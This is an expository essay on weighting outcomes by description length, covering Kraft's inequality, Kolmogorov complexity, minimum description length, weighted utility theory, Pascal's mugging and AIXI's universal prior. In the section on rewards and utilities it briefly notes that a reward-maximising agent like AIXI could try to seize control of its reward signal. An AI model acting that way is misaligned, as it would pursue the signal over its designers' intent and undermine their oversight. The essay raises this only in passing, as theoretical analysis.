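# Weighting outcomes by the length of their shortest description: complexity in an agent's utility, and why it is hard to compute

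## Description length, probability and utility

An agent that acts under uncertainty can compare its options by expected utility: it multiplies the value of each possible result of an action by that result's probability and adds up the products. A complexity weight is a further number for each possible result, and it shrinks as the shortest description of that result gets longer. A world that a ten-line program can generate would carry more weight than a world whose every detail needs its own line. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's information content by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Writers on induction, decision theory and ethics have interpreted such a weight as a probability, a degree of concern, a limit on how large a utility may be, and utility itself. These interpretations all rely on a few tools from decision theory,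 coding theory and statistics.

### Expected utility

An outcome is a complete result of an action that the agent can value. For what comes later it helps to think of it as a string of symbols, since any finite record can take that form. The utility of an outcome is a real number that measures how good the outcome is. Most contemporary decision theorists take it to measure preference, while Bentham and Mill took it to measure pleasure; the arithmetic is the same either way. The expected utility of an action A is

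EU(A) = sum over outcomes o of P(o given A) × U(o).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered in any weather (utility 5). Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it does not (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

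If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as the order of the outcomes. An agent can multiply all its utilities by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, without changing any choice. Multiplying each outcome's utility by its own weight, however, can change the agent's choices.

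### Codes, and why L bits correspond to a probability of 2^-L

A binary code assigns each outcome a string of 0s and 1s, called its code word. Some codes become ambiguous when code words are joined together. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of three symbols a, b and c with the code words 0, 10 and 01. The message 010 could then mean a followed by b, or c followed by a, because the code word for a is also the beginning of the code word for c. In a prefix code, no code word begins another, so a reader going from left to right can immediately tell where each one ends without separators.

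Here is a prefix code for four outcomes:

| Outcome | Code word | Length L in bits | Weight 2^-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| second | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| third | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| fourth | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

The message 0111100 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 10 and 0: first, fourth, second, first.

Short words are scarce in such a code, because every short word rules out all the longer ones that begin with it. The Kraft inequality, proved by L. G. Kraft, states that a prefix code with word lengths L1, L2, L3 and so on exists if and only if the sum of the numbers 2^-L is at most 1. The sum cannot be higher because each word of L bits takes up a share of 2^-L of all the infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Half of them begin with 0, for example, and a quarter begin with 10. No infinite string can begin with two different words of a prefix code, so the shares don't overlap and their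 total cannot exceed 1. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) illustrates this with disjoint intervals, each of length 2^-L. The four lengths in the table reach the limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The lengths 1, 2, 2 and 3 would total 9/8, so no prefix code has them.

If Kraft's sum, the total of 2^-L over all the words of a prefix code, where L is a word's length in bits, equals 1, then the values 2^-L form a probability distribution. If the results of fair coin tosses are fed to the decoder as bits, 2^-L is the chance that they spell out a given word of L bits. Conversely, for any distribution P there is a prefix code in which an outcome of probability P(x) has a word of −log P(x) bits, rounded up (all logarithms here are to base 2). If Kraft's sum is less than 1, the distribution is called defective, and the leftover probability is assigned to an imaginary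 outcome that never occurs.

When the four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code in the table averages 1.75 bits per outcome, and no code does better. Giving each outcome a two-bit word would take 2 bits. If the four outcomes are equally probable, the same code averages 2.25 bits, which is worse than the two-bit words. It is still a valid code and its weights still add up to 1, but those weights are not the probabilities of the outcomes. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, accordingly call the link between codes and distributions a formal correspondence. I think this matters a great deal, because it means that 2^-L can have the form of a probability without being anyone's estimate of how likely the outcome is.

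### The shortest program

The length of a description depends on the code. To measure the complexity of an outcome itself, algorithmic information theory takes the most general code available, a programming language in which one can write any computation at all. Fix one universal machine U, the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

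K(x) = the smallest length of p such that U(p) = x.

The programs must form a prefix code. Otherwise the total weight is infinite, because there are 2^n binary strings of length n, each with weight 2^-n, so every length contributes 1. Ray Solomonoff, who first worked out these ideas, met this problem in a 1960 report and dealt with it by adding an extra discount for length, as Gács and Vitányi recount in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (2011). Levin and Gács introduced the prefix version of K in 1974, and Chaitin did so in 1975, according to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010). Kraft's inequality applies to this version, so the complexity weights 2^-K(x) of all strings sum to at most 1.

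A program can print a string of a million zeros using a short loop and the number 1,000,000. In the self-delimiting code for whole numbers that Grünwald and Vitányi use, a number n takes about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits, which is about 30 bits here. The string's complexity K is therefore at most about 30 bits plus the fixed length of the loop.

The record of a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) descriptions shorter than n−k bits, so only a fraction below 2^-k of the strings can be shortened by more than k bits. For the million tosses, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. A program can always include the record in full, which takes a million bits plus a little overhead, and for nearly every record this is close to the shortest program.

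A fair coin would produce either string with the same probability, 2^-1,000,000. K differs between them because it depends only on the string itself, not on the process that produced it. The first million binary digits of π have a complexity that is tiny compared with their length, even though they look like coin tosses, because a program of fixed size can compute them when given the number of digits.

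Solomonoff used program length because he wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov came to the same measure independently while studying information and randomness, and published it in 1965. Gregory Chaitin was the third to find it, in papers that Grünwald dates to 1966 and 1969. Kolmogorov acknowledged Solomonoff's work from 1968 onward, but by then the measure was already becoming known by Kolmogorov's name.

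### Changing the machine

K would be of little use if it meant something unrelated in every programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The constant depends on the two machines and not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi prove the bound with LISP and Java. A single LISP program can translate any Java program into LISP. Putting that translator in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP description of x that is longer by a fixed amount. A translator in the other direction gives the other half of the bound. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) has a one-sided form that also covers machines too weak to be universal. For any prefix-free machine M, K(x) is at most K_M(x) plus a constant that depends on M.

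If K(x) changes by up to c bits, the weight 2^-K(x) can change by a factor of up to 2^c. For long strings, c is small relative to K(x), but it can determine which of two short strings has the greater weight.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

The weight 2^-K(x) counts one program, the shortest. Solomonoff's universal prior counts them all. Feed a universal machine an endless run of fair coin tosses as its input and ask how probable it is that its output begins with x. The answer, in the form that Levin later gave it, is

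M(x) = sum of 2^-length(p) over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where each p stops at the bit that completes x. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, included among several models one that sets prior probabilities by the lengths of such inputs. To predict, one divides: the probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x).

M differs from 2^-K in two ways. It sums over every program that produces x, so a string with many moderately short descriptions gets extra weight. It also includes programs whose output only begins with x, whereas K requires the machine to print x and stop. The effect of this second difference can be large, as with a run of n zeros. A program that prints zeros forever has a fixed length, so M of the run never falls below a fixed positive number, however large n becomes. A program that stops after exactly n zeros has to contain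 n in some form, so 2^-K of the run approaches zero as n grows.

Counting every program that produces x, rather than only the shortest, makes little difference. By Levin's coding theorem, the sum of 2^-length over all programs that print x and stop exceeds the shortest program's contribution by at most a constant factor. That is why Grünwald and Vitányi can define their universal distribution as 2^-K(x), and why it often does no harm to speak of "the" universal prior. Neither quantity is quite a probability distribution, because some inputs run without ever producing the required output, and their share of the probability is lost. Solomonoff argued for rescaling M to make up the loss.

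### Minimum description length

No program computes K for every string, so anyone who wants numbers has to settle for a narrower code. Minimum description length, or MDL, is the principle of choosing the hypothesis H that gives the shortest total description of the data D in two parts:

L(H) + L(D given H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the number needed to state the data using the hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns the data probability P, then L(D given H) is −log P, by the correspondence between codes and probabilities.

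Suppose that the data are 10,000 bits, of which 2,000 are ones. The fair-coin hypothesis has no number to specify and uses one bit per symbol, or 10,000 in all. A rival hypothesis includes the count of ones, which can be anything from 0 to 10,000 and so takes 14 bits to specify. With the proportion of ones fixed at one fifth, each one takes about 2.32 bits and each zero about 0.32, for a total of about 7,219 bits. Adding the 14 bits for the count gives 7,233, which is nearly 2,770 fewer than the fair-coin description uses. (Both descriptions also need one bit to identify the hypothesis, which doesn't affect the difference.)

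With 5,050 ones, however, the fair coin gives the shorter total description, even though the other hypothesis fits the data slightly better. Stating the proportion of ones takes 14 bits and shortens the data by less than one. Including the count starts to reduce the total at around 5,220 ones. The same trade-off applies to curve fitting. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every data point, but its coefficients take so many bits to write down that a simpler curve with small errors usually has the shorter total description.

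The main weakness is L(H), because a hypothesis can be short under one code and long under another. Grünwald warns that a careless choice of code makes the whole procedure arbitrary. Refined versions of MDL use a single code for a whole family of hypotheses instead of encoding one hypothesis separately. Such codes are attainable only for certain families, as *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021) notes, so in practice people often use the two-part version. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys the later refinements. Grünwald denies that MDL assumes simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. He regards it as a strategy for learning from limited data that can be sensible even when the source of the data is very complicated.

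Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978. Accounts of what influenced him conflict. Gács and Vitányi report that Rissanen said he built on Solomonoff's work, while Grünwald writes that he did not know of it at the time and was inspired by Kolmogorov's 1965 paper. Chris Wallace and Boulton had published the first work on a similar method, minimum message length, in 1968, without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity. Their method also looks for the shortest message that encodes a model and then the data, but it starts from a prior distribution that expresses the modeller's beliefs, and Rissanen wanted to avoid such a prior.

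### The ideal and the computable length

K(x) and a description length L(x) are both measured in bits and are easy to confuse. K(x) accounts for every regularity that any program could exploit, relative to a reference machine, and no general method can compute it. L(x) is the length of x under one chosen code, and a computer can calculate it. A decoder for a computable prefix code is itself a prefix-free machine, so by the one-sided invariance theorem K(x) is at most L(x) plus a constant that depends on the decoder. A small L(x) therefore proves that x is simple, up to that constant, but a large L(x) doesn't prove that x is complex, because x may have a regularity that the code cannot express. For example, a code that registers only the proportion of ones needs about a million bits for the first million binary digits of π, although a short program can generate them.

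## Where a complexity weight can enter a decision

A complexity weight can enter a decision in four ways. It can be the probability of a hypothesis, as in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where every extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's probability. It can be a degree of concern, as in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), where it sets how strongly a mind should value the utility of another mind-state. It can limit the magnitude of utility, so that only an outcome with a long description can be enormously good or bad. Or a code length can serve as the utility itself, as johnswentworth proposes in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021).

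The most direct proposal leaves the agent's probabilities and utilities alone and attaches a separate weight w(o) = 2^-L(o) to each outcome o.

### Why anyone would want such a weight

One attraction of favouring outcomes with short descriptions is that they are easier to picture, compare and check, and an agent that favours them will tend to keep its plans simple. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an essay about tiny chances of vast payoffs, sketched an agent that adds up everyone's happiness at each moment, multiplying each entry by a weight that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to specify the person and the time. The agent describes people from its own standpoint, so "me, now" takes few bits, "my wife, an hour from now" takes only a few more, and a stranger in a distant century takes many more.

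Another commenter doubted that any workable language would give the right description lengths. The commenter added that nothing gives "my wife" more weight than the girl in the next seat on a bus unless the weights already reflect what the agent cares about. The proposer replied that real people's preferences do fade with distance in space, time and concept, and claimed only to have sketched a plausible kind of agent.

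Someone who only wants plans that take little effort can also get them without discounting outcomes. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), a player's utility can depend on the complexity of the program it runs, so the player may prefer a faster program to one with better output. This penalizes the player's own effort, whereas a weight of 2^-L(o) discounts an outcome even if it took little effort to bring about.

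The stronger reason to use a complexity weight is that it resists contrived outcomes. Suppose a stranger offers to create 10^100 happy lives in return for a favour, and the agent assigns the promise a probability of 10^-21 (the figures come from the essay). The expected number of lives is 10^79, so an agent that counts lives linearly will do almost any favour. The essay's remedy is to ignore probabilities so small that such a deal would probably never succeed in a lifetime. A complexity weight works more gradually. Each detail the stranger's story needs adds bits to the description, and twenty extra bits divide the weight by about a million.

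A complexity weight helps much less against very large payoffs. *Pascal's Mugging: Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities* illustrates this with Knuth's arrow notation, in which 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987 and adding one more arrow gives a number far too long to write out. If "10^100 happy lives" takes 50 bits, its weight is about 10^-15, and the weighted expectation is still around 10^64 lives. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* suggests applying utility to low-level descriptions of the world, which would not contain the stranger's shorthand. But a program that specifies one happy life and repeats it 10^100 times is hardly longer than a program for one life.

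Weights on individual people would do better. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the people and times sum to at most 1, so if momentary happiness runs from −1 to +1, the weighted total can't exceed 1, however many lives the stranger promises. A weight on whole outcomes doesn't give this limit, which comes from weighting the concern for each person.

### Two rules

The multiplied rule puts the weight straight into the sum:

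multiplied score of an action = sum over o of P(o) × w(o) × u(o),

where P(o) is the probability of o given the action. This is ordinary expected utility with a new utility function, w·u in place of u, and all the standard theorems about expected utility apply to it.

The normalised rule divides that sum by the action's expected weight:

normalised score of an action = [sum of P(o) × w(o) × u(o)] / [sum of P(o) × w(o)].

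Economists call this weighted utility theory. Soo Hong Chew and K. R. MacCrimmon introduced it in 1979, according to HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility*. The weight w can be any positive function of the outcomes, so it need not depend on description length. It forms part of the agent's preferences among gambles.

Suppose that a safe action gives outcome A for certain, while a risky action gives B or D with equal chance.

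| Outcome | Length L in bits | Weight w | Utility u | w × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1/16 | 20 | 1.25 |

Without weights, the risky action scores 13 and the safe action 8. The risky action's multiplied score is half of 3 plus half of 1.25, or 2.125, still slightly higher than the safe action's 2. Its expected weight is half of 1/2 plus half of 1/16, or 0.28125, so its normalised score is 2.125/0.28125, or about 7.56. This is lower than the safe action's normalised score of 2/0.25 = 8.

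The normalised rule in effect changes the odds. B has eight times D's weight, so the agent treats a fair coin as if it favoured B by eight to one, and 6 × 8/9 + 20 × 1/9 is again about 7.56. According to *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion*, an agent that treats a state's consequences as evidence of the state's probability may, under reasonable circumstances, act as though it were maximising weighted utility. On this reading, an agent with complexity weights would act as though outcomes that take longer to describe were less likely.

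The two rules differ most when nothing is uncertain. If an outcome is certain, its weight cancels out of the normalised score and leaves only its utility. An agent that can choose between A, B and D will therefore pick D, whatever the description lengths. Under the multiplied rule, the same agent picks B, which has the lowest utility of the three, giving up 14 units of utility for a description three bits shorter. Only the multiplied rule therefore favours outcomes for being simple.

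### Independence

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, an agent that prefers gamble p to gamble q should also prefer, for example, a 10% chance of p to a 10% chance of q when the other 90% leads to the same thing in both cases. The multiplied rule satisfies the axiom because it is an expected-utility rule.

To see how the normalised rule violates it, add an outcome E in which nothing happens, with utility 0, a length of three bits and a weight of 1/8. The agent now has a 90% chance of E and a 10% chance of getting to carry out its chosen action. The safe action scores

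(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.125) = 0.2/0.1375, or about 1.45,

and the risky action scores

(0.1 × 2.125) / (0.1 × 0.28125 + 0.9 × 0.125) = 0.2125/0.140625, or about 1.51.

The agent now prefers the risky action, although it prefers the safe one when E is impossible. It switches from safe to risky once the chance of E exceeds two thirds. The risky action has the greater expected weight, so mixing in a poor outcome lowers its average less.

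This makes the agent's choices inconsistent over time. Before the draw, the agent plans to take the risky action if it escapes E, but once it has escaped, it prefers the safe one. It might pay a small fee to commit to the plan in advance and another to undo it later.

Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, shows that independence fails unless the same preferences can be represented with a constant weight w, in which case the theory reduces to expected utility.

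Economists accepted violations of independence because people seem to violate it too. In a choice problem that Maurice Allais devised in 1953, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Weighted utility can fit both choices, which no expected-utility function can. One example gives $0, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 0.95 and 1, and weights of 1, 0.9 and 1. The certain million then has a value of 0.95, compared with about 0.945 for the first gamble, and the 10% chance of $5 million has a value of 0.1, compared with about 0.095 for the 11% chance of $1 million.

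Weighted utility theory keeps much of the structure of expected utility. We can draw each gamble over three outcomes as a point in a triangle, with lines joining the gambles that the agent finds equally good. Under expected utility, these lines are straight and parallel. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) explains that a weaker axiom called betweenness requires only that they be straight. In weighted utility theory, the lines can fan out from a single point, but that point lies outside the triangle, where some probabilities would be negative. The lines therefore never cross inside the triangle, so the agent's preferences contain no cycles.

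Fishburn challenges even this structure with an example. Someone is indifferent between $0 for certain and an even gamble on winning $2,000 or losing $1,000. The same person is indifferent between an even chance of $2,000 or nothing and an 80% chance of winning $2,000 with a 20% chance of losing $1,000. Under the normalised rule, this requires the first gamble to have one and a half times the weight of $0. The person is also indifferent between an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing and a 70% chance of losing $1,000 with a 30% chance of winning $2,000, which requires the first gamble to have two thirds of the weight of $0. No weights can meet both requirements, so the rule cannot represent these preferences, which Fishburn thinks are not unreasonable.

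Giving up independence seems harder to justify for a complexity weight than it was for Chew and MacCrimmon, who could choose w to match the choices that people make. If an agent sets w to 2^-L, its departures from independence depend on its code lengths, and there is no similar evidence that those departures match anything the agent wants. The remaining use of the weight is to make an agent wary of complicated outcomes in a gamble, if the agent can accept changes of plan.

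### Where zero utility lies

The multiplied rule avoids those changes of plan, but its results depend on where zero is set on the utility scale, which normally doesn't matter. Subtracting 6 from every utility in the example gives A, B and D utilities of 2, 0 and 14.

| Rule | Safe | Risky | Choice | Safe, less 6 | Risky, less 6 | Choice, less 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 8 | 13 | risky | 2 | 7 | risky |
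| Multiplied | 2 | 2.125 | risky | 0.5 | 0.4375 | safe |
| Normalised | 8 | 7.56 | safe | 2 | 1.56 | safe |

Only the multiplied rule gives a different choice when c is subtracted from every utility. The subtraction lowers an action's multiplied score by c times its expected weight, and the two actions have different expected weights, 0.25 and 0.28125. They tie at c = 4, where A, B and D all have a weighted utility of 1, so the agent is indifferent between outcomes whose original utilities were 8, 6 and 20. If c is very large, the agent seeks the lowest expected weight, which means the most complicated outcomes it can find. Adding a large number to every utility makes the agent favor simple outcomes almost regardless of what else happens.

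Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives an equation that helps to explain the difference. If v is an action's normalised score, then

sum of P(o) × [w(o) × u(o) + (1 − w(o)) × v] = v.

An outcome with a weight of 1/16 contributes one sixteenth of its own utility plus fifteen sixteenths of the action's overall value. Under the multiplied rule, the second term is zero, as if D had one chance in sixteen of happening and were otherwise replaced by an outcome of zero utility. Moving the zero point of the utility scale changes which outcome replaces D.

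Whether that matters depends on how the agent got its utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the usual method of assigning utilities with three holiday destinations. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent these preferences, but 1, 4 and 5 represent them equally well, so the scale has no true zero.

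The person's answers also already reflect any fondness for simple outcomes. If Bangkok had a weight of 1/2 and Cardiff 1/4, the multiplied rule would rank Bangkok above Cardiff, by 3/8 to 1/4, even though the person said they preferred Cardiff.

The multiplied rule therefore needs a utility that measures something narrower than preference, on a scale whose zero is not arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention an assumption of this kind, that a privileged option has zero utility for every rational agent. The commenter's happiness scale from −1 to +1 would work if its midpoint marks a moment that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. An agent without such a scale has to use the normalised rule or drop the complexity weight.

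### Complicated harms

Even when utility has a true zero, multiplying by the weight shrinks bad outcomes as much as good ones, so the agent will do less to avoid a bad outcome that has a long description. An agent that follows this rule would choose a certain loss of 20 with a four-bit description over a certain loss of 6 with a two-bit description, because −20/16 = −1.25 is better than −6/4 = −1.5.

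The normalised rule gets that choice right because both losses are certain, but it goes wrong once there is risk. Let H be a harm with utility −20, a length of four bits and a weight of 1/16. Suppose an action leads to B or H with equal probability, and the alternative is E, where nothing happens. The gamble has an expected utility of −7, but its multiplied score is 0.875 and its normalised score is about 3.11. Both are higher than E's score of 0, so the agent gambles under either rule.

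Real harms often need long descriptions, which lowers their weight. Describing an industrial accident means specifying particular people, injuries and failures, while "everything went as planned" takes a few words. The agent can also make a harm look smaller by describing it in more detail. In the discussion of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, one commenter imagines an unhealthy diet that raises the risk of each of a million diseases by one in a million. The commenter is criticizing a rule of ignoring small probabilities, under which an agent would dismiss each disease individually but take "some disease or other" seriously. A complexity weight has much the same effect. Picking out one disease from a million takes about 20 bits, so each named disease gets roughly a millionth of the weight of "some disease". If the agent lists the diseases separately, their probabilities add up as before,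 but its total concern about disease falls by a factor of about a million.

If an agent discounts only benefits and counts every harm in full, the weight gives no protection when the stranger who promised 10^100 happy lives threatens 10^100 miserable ones instead. To protect against both promises and threats, the agent has to discount both benefits and harms, and it will then neglect some real harms because their descriptions are long. The weight is therefore tolerable only where the worst outcomes are either mild or easy to describe.

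### Complexity counted twice

So far the probabilities have come from outside, like those of a fair coin. LessWrong's reference page *Pascal's Mugging* describes another common method, which is to take them from a universal prior that already penalises complexity. If P(o) is proportional to 2^-K(o) and the agent also applies a weight of 2^-K(o), the product is proportional to 2^-2K(o). Each extra bit then divides an outcome's contribution by four instead of two. An outcome that is ten bits more complex needs about a million times the utility to contribute as much, compared with about a thousand times under the prior alone.

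Evidence also affects the two penalties differently. Enough supporting observations can make a hypothesis with a low prior probability nearly certain, but they don't change the weight. If the agent observes that an action will bring about D, P(D) rises to 1 but w(D) stays at 1/16.

The overlap is often partial, because a simple process can produce a complicated result. *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (2012) distinguishes the shortest description an observer can find for an event from the shortest program the world would need to generate it. In a fair lottery, every combination of numbers is equally hard to generate, but 1–2–3–4–5–6 is much easier to describe than most. Probability should depend on how hard the draw is to generate. But if the winning numbers are part of the outcome, an agent with complexity weights will pay more for the ticket 1–2–3–4–5–6 than for an ordinary ticket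 with the same prize and the same chance of winning.

The separate weight is therefore of little use. If an outcome is hard to describe because the world would need a long program to produce it, a good prior already accounts for that. If the description and the program differ in length, as in the lottery, the weight only adds a preference for outcomes that are easy to describe. The weight can still help an agent whose probabilities ignore complexity, such as one that accepts a stranger's story at the odds the stranger quotes. But that agent's mistake is in its probabilities, and if it corrects them instead of adding a weight, later evidence can still change its mind.

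## Simplicity as probability

To correct the probabilities, an agent applies the complexity weight to hypotheses about the world rather than to outcomes. An outcome's probability then comes from all the hypotheses that predict it. The standard model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical definition of general intelligence.

### AIXI's mixture

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A hypothesis ν gives a probability for each possible next percept, given the actions and percepts so far. AIXI considers every hypothesis whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and its overall belief is the mixture

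ξ(percepts given actions) = sum over ν of 2^-K(ν) × ν(percepts given actions).

A policy π specifies an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. Its value is its expected total reward:

V(π) = sum over steps t and histories h of length t of γ_t × r(h) × ξ(h under π).

Here r(h) is the reward at the end of h, and γ_t is a discount that keeps the total finite. AIXI follows the policy with the highest V.

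*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) states the same rule in terms of programs. In each cycle, AIXI keeps only the programs that would have produced exactly the percepts it has seen. It weights each remaining program q by 2^-length(q), scores each policy by the weighted sum of the future rewards it would earn across these programs, and takes the first action of the best policy. Hutter can use plain length instead of K because the sum already includes the shortest equivalent of every program.

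Each extra bit of complexity in a hypothesis takes one extra bit of evidence to overcome. Suppose one hypothesis is 10 bits long and gives each percept so far a probability of 1/2, while another is 30 bits long and predicts each percept with certainty. The shorter one starts about a million times as probable. After 20 percepts the two are equally probable, and after 30 the longer one is 1,024 times as probable. When the weight is on hypotheses rather than outcomes, an agent loses most of its reason to prefer the lottery ticket 1–2–3–4–5–6, because a history of ordinary draws favours the hypothesis of a fair lottery, which gives every ticket the same chance.

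The reward is part of AIXI's percept, so a hypothesis has to specify what earns reward as well as what happens. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that simpler reward functions are exponentially more likely a priori, just as simpler environments are. AIXI therefore starts out biased towards simple accounts of what earns reward. It is uncomputable, but Hutter constructed a time-limited version called AIXItl.

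### What the prior guarantees

The best argument for the weight 2^-K is a guarantee about prediction. Suppose that an agent only forecasts a sequence, its forecasts don't affect what comes next, and each mistake costs at most 1. Let L be the expected total loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities μ. Hutter's bound says that the universal forecaster's expected extra loss is at most

2 ln 2 × K(μ) + 2 × √(L × ln 2 × K(μ)).

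If K(μ) is 100 bits and the informed forecaster loses nothing, the universal one loses at most about 139, however long the sequence runs. If the informed forecaster loses 10,000, the universal one loses at most about 1,800 more. The agent need not assume the world is simple. It loses more while learning a complicated world, but the extra loss grows only gradually with complexity.

Acting is harder, as in Hutter's example of a set of environments where one complicated action always earns 1 and every other action earns 0. An agent can only try the actions in some order, and in the worst case it fails on the order of 2^K(μ) times, where K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. If that complexity is 20 bits, the agent fails about a million times.

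In another of his examples, the first action leads permanently either to "heaven", where every reward is 1, or to "hell", where every reward is 0. Two possible environments differ only in which action leads where, so any agent that does well in one gets no reward in the other. AIXI's first action depends on which environment has more prior weight. Evidence of a mistake would arrive too late to correct it.

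### From rewards to utilities

AIXI maximises an external reward signal, which may be a poor stand-in for what its designers want, and the agent could try to seize control of that signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function u that assigns a number to each complete history, so percepts no longer need to contain rewards. The prior remains the same mixture with weights 2^-K(ν), and the agent chooses the policy that maximises the expected value of u.

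The utility function has to be continuous. Roughly, two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility, however they differ afterwards. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter show this with an agent that gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first takes action 1. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 11 earns slightly more, so the agent always does better to wait one more step, but if it waits forever, it earns nothing.

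Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Because there are finitely many possible actions and percepts here, continuity also makes u bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed numbers.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

AIXI's mixture loses probability just as Solomonoff's prior does, because a program might print ten percepts and then run forever without printing another. AIXI can't exclude all such programs because no algorithm can identify them all. If utility is defined over complete histories, the agent's designer therefore has to decide what utility to assign to the lost probability.

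One answer is that the agent dies. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that losing probability has the same effect on a reward-maximising agent as a chance of entering a state where every future reward is 0. If all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will take any action that leads to certain death, because death is the best outcome available. If rewards are non-negative, it avoids such actions when it has a better option. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on where zero is set, as it did under the multiplied rule.

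AIXI's belief that it will die also fades as it survives, because every new percept is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted none. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated chance of dying on the path it is following tends to zero, whatever the true risk. AIXI may still regard actions it hasn't tried as deadly.

Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as ignorance. A hypothesis that stops predicting leaves open what comes next, so it represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability. The agent then needs a rule for making choices with a set of distributions instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set.

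Their "perilous" environment shows how much the choice between death and ignorance can matter. The agent has two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 earns 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t counts for 2^-t. Always choosing action 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1.

If the agent always chooses action 2, it reaches the reward at step t with probability 2^-t. Under the death reading, this policy is worth

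2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3,

so action 1 is better.

Under the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation of each interrupted history. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always choosing action 2 therefore counts as a reward of 1 at every step, which adds up to 1, plus an extra 1 at each step the agent survives, which adds up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. The total is 4/3, which reverses the choice. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value is higher than 2/3 here but don't give the figure.

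| Possible rewards | Always 1, either reading | Always 2, as death | Always 2, as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1 and 2, with 0 never paid | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 and 1 (1 subtracted from each) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards makes the worst continuation worth 0, so the agent goes back to action 1, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always agree when rewards are non-negative and 0 is among them. Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the choice under the death reading but not under the ignorance reading, where the values of both policies fall by the same amount. The ignorance reading therefore depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible, but not on the zero point.

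AIXI's own lost probability seems more natural to read as ignorance than as a chance of death. A program that gets stuck in a loop has failed as a hypothesis, which is not evidence of danger. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the lost probability tends to match the chance of death. They also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Solomonoff's rescaling would avoid that assumption, but in the perilous environment it would ignore the interruptions and value action 2 at 2. One technical advantage of the pessimistic value is that a program can approximate it from below whenever it can approximate the utilities and the mixture from below.

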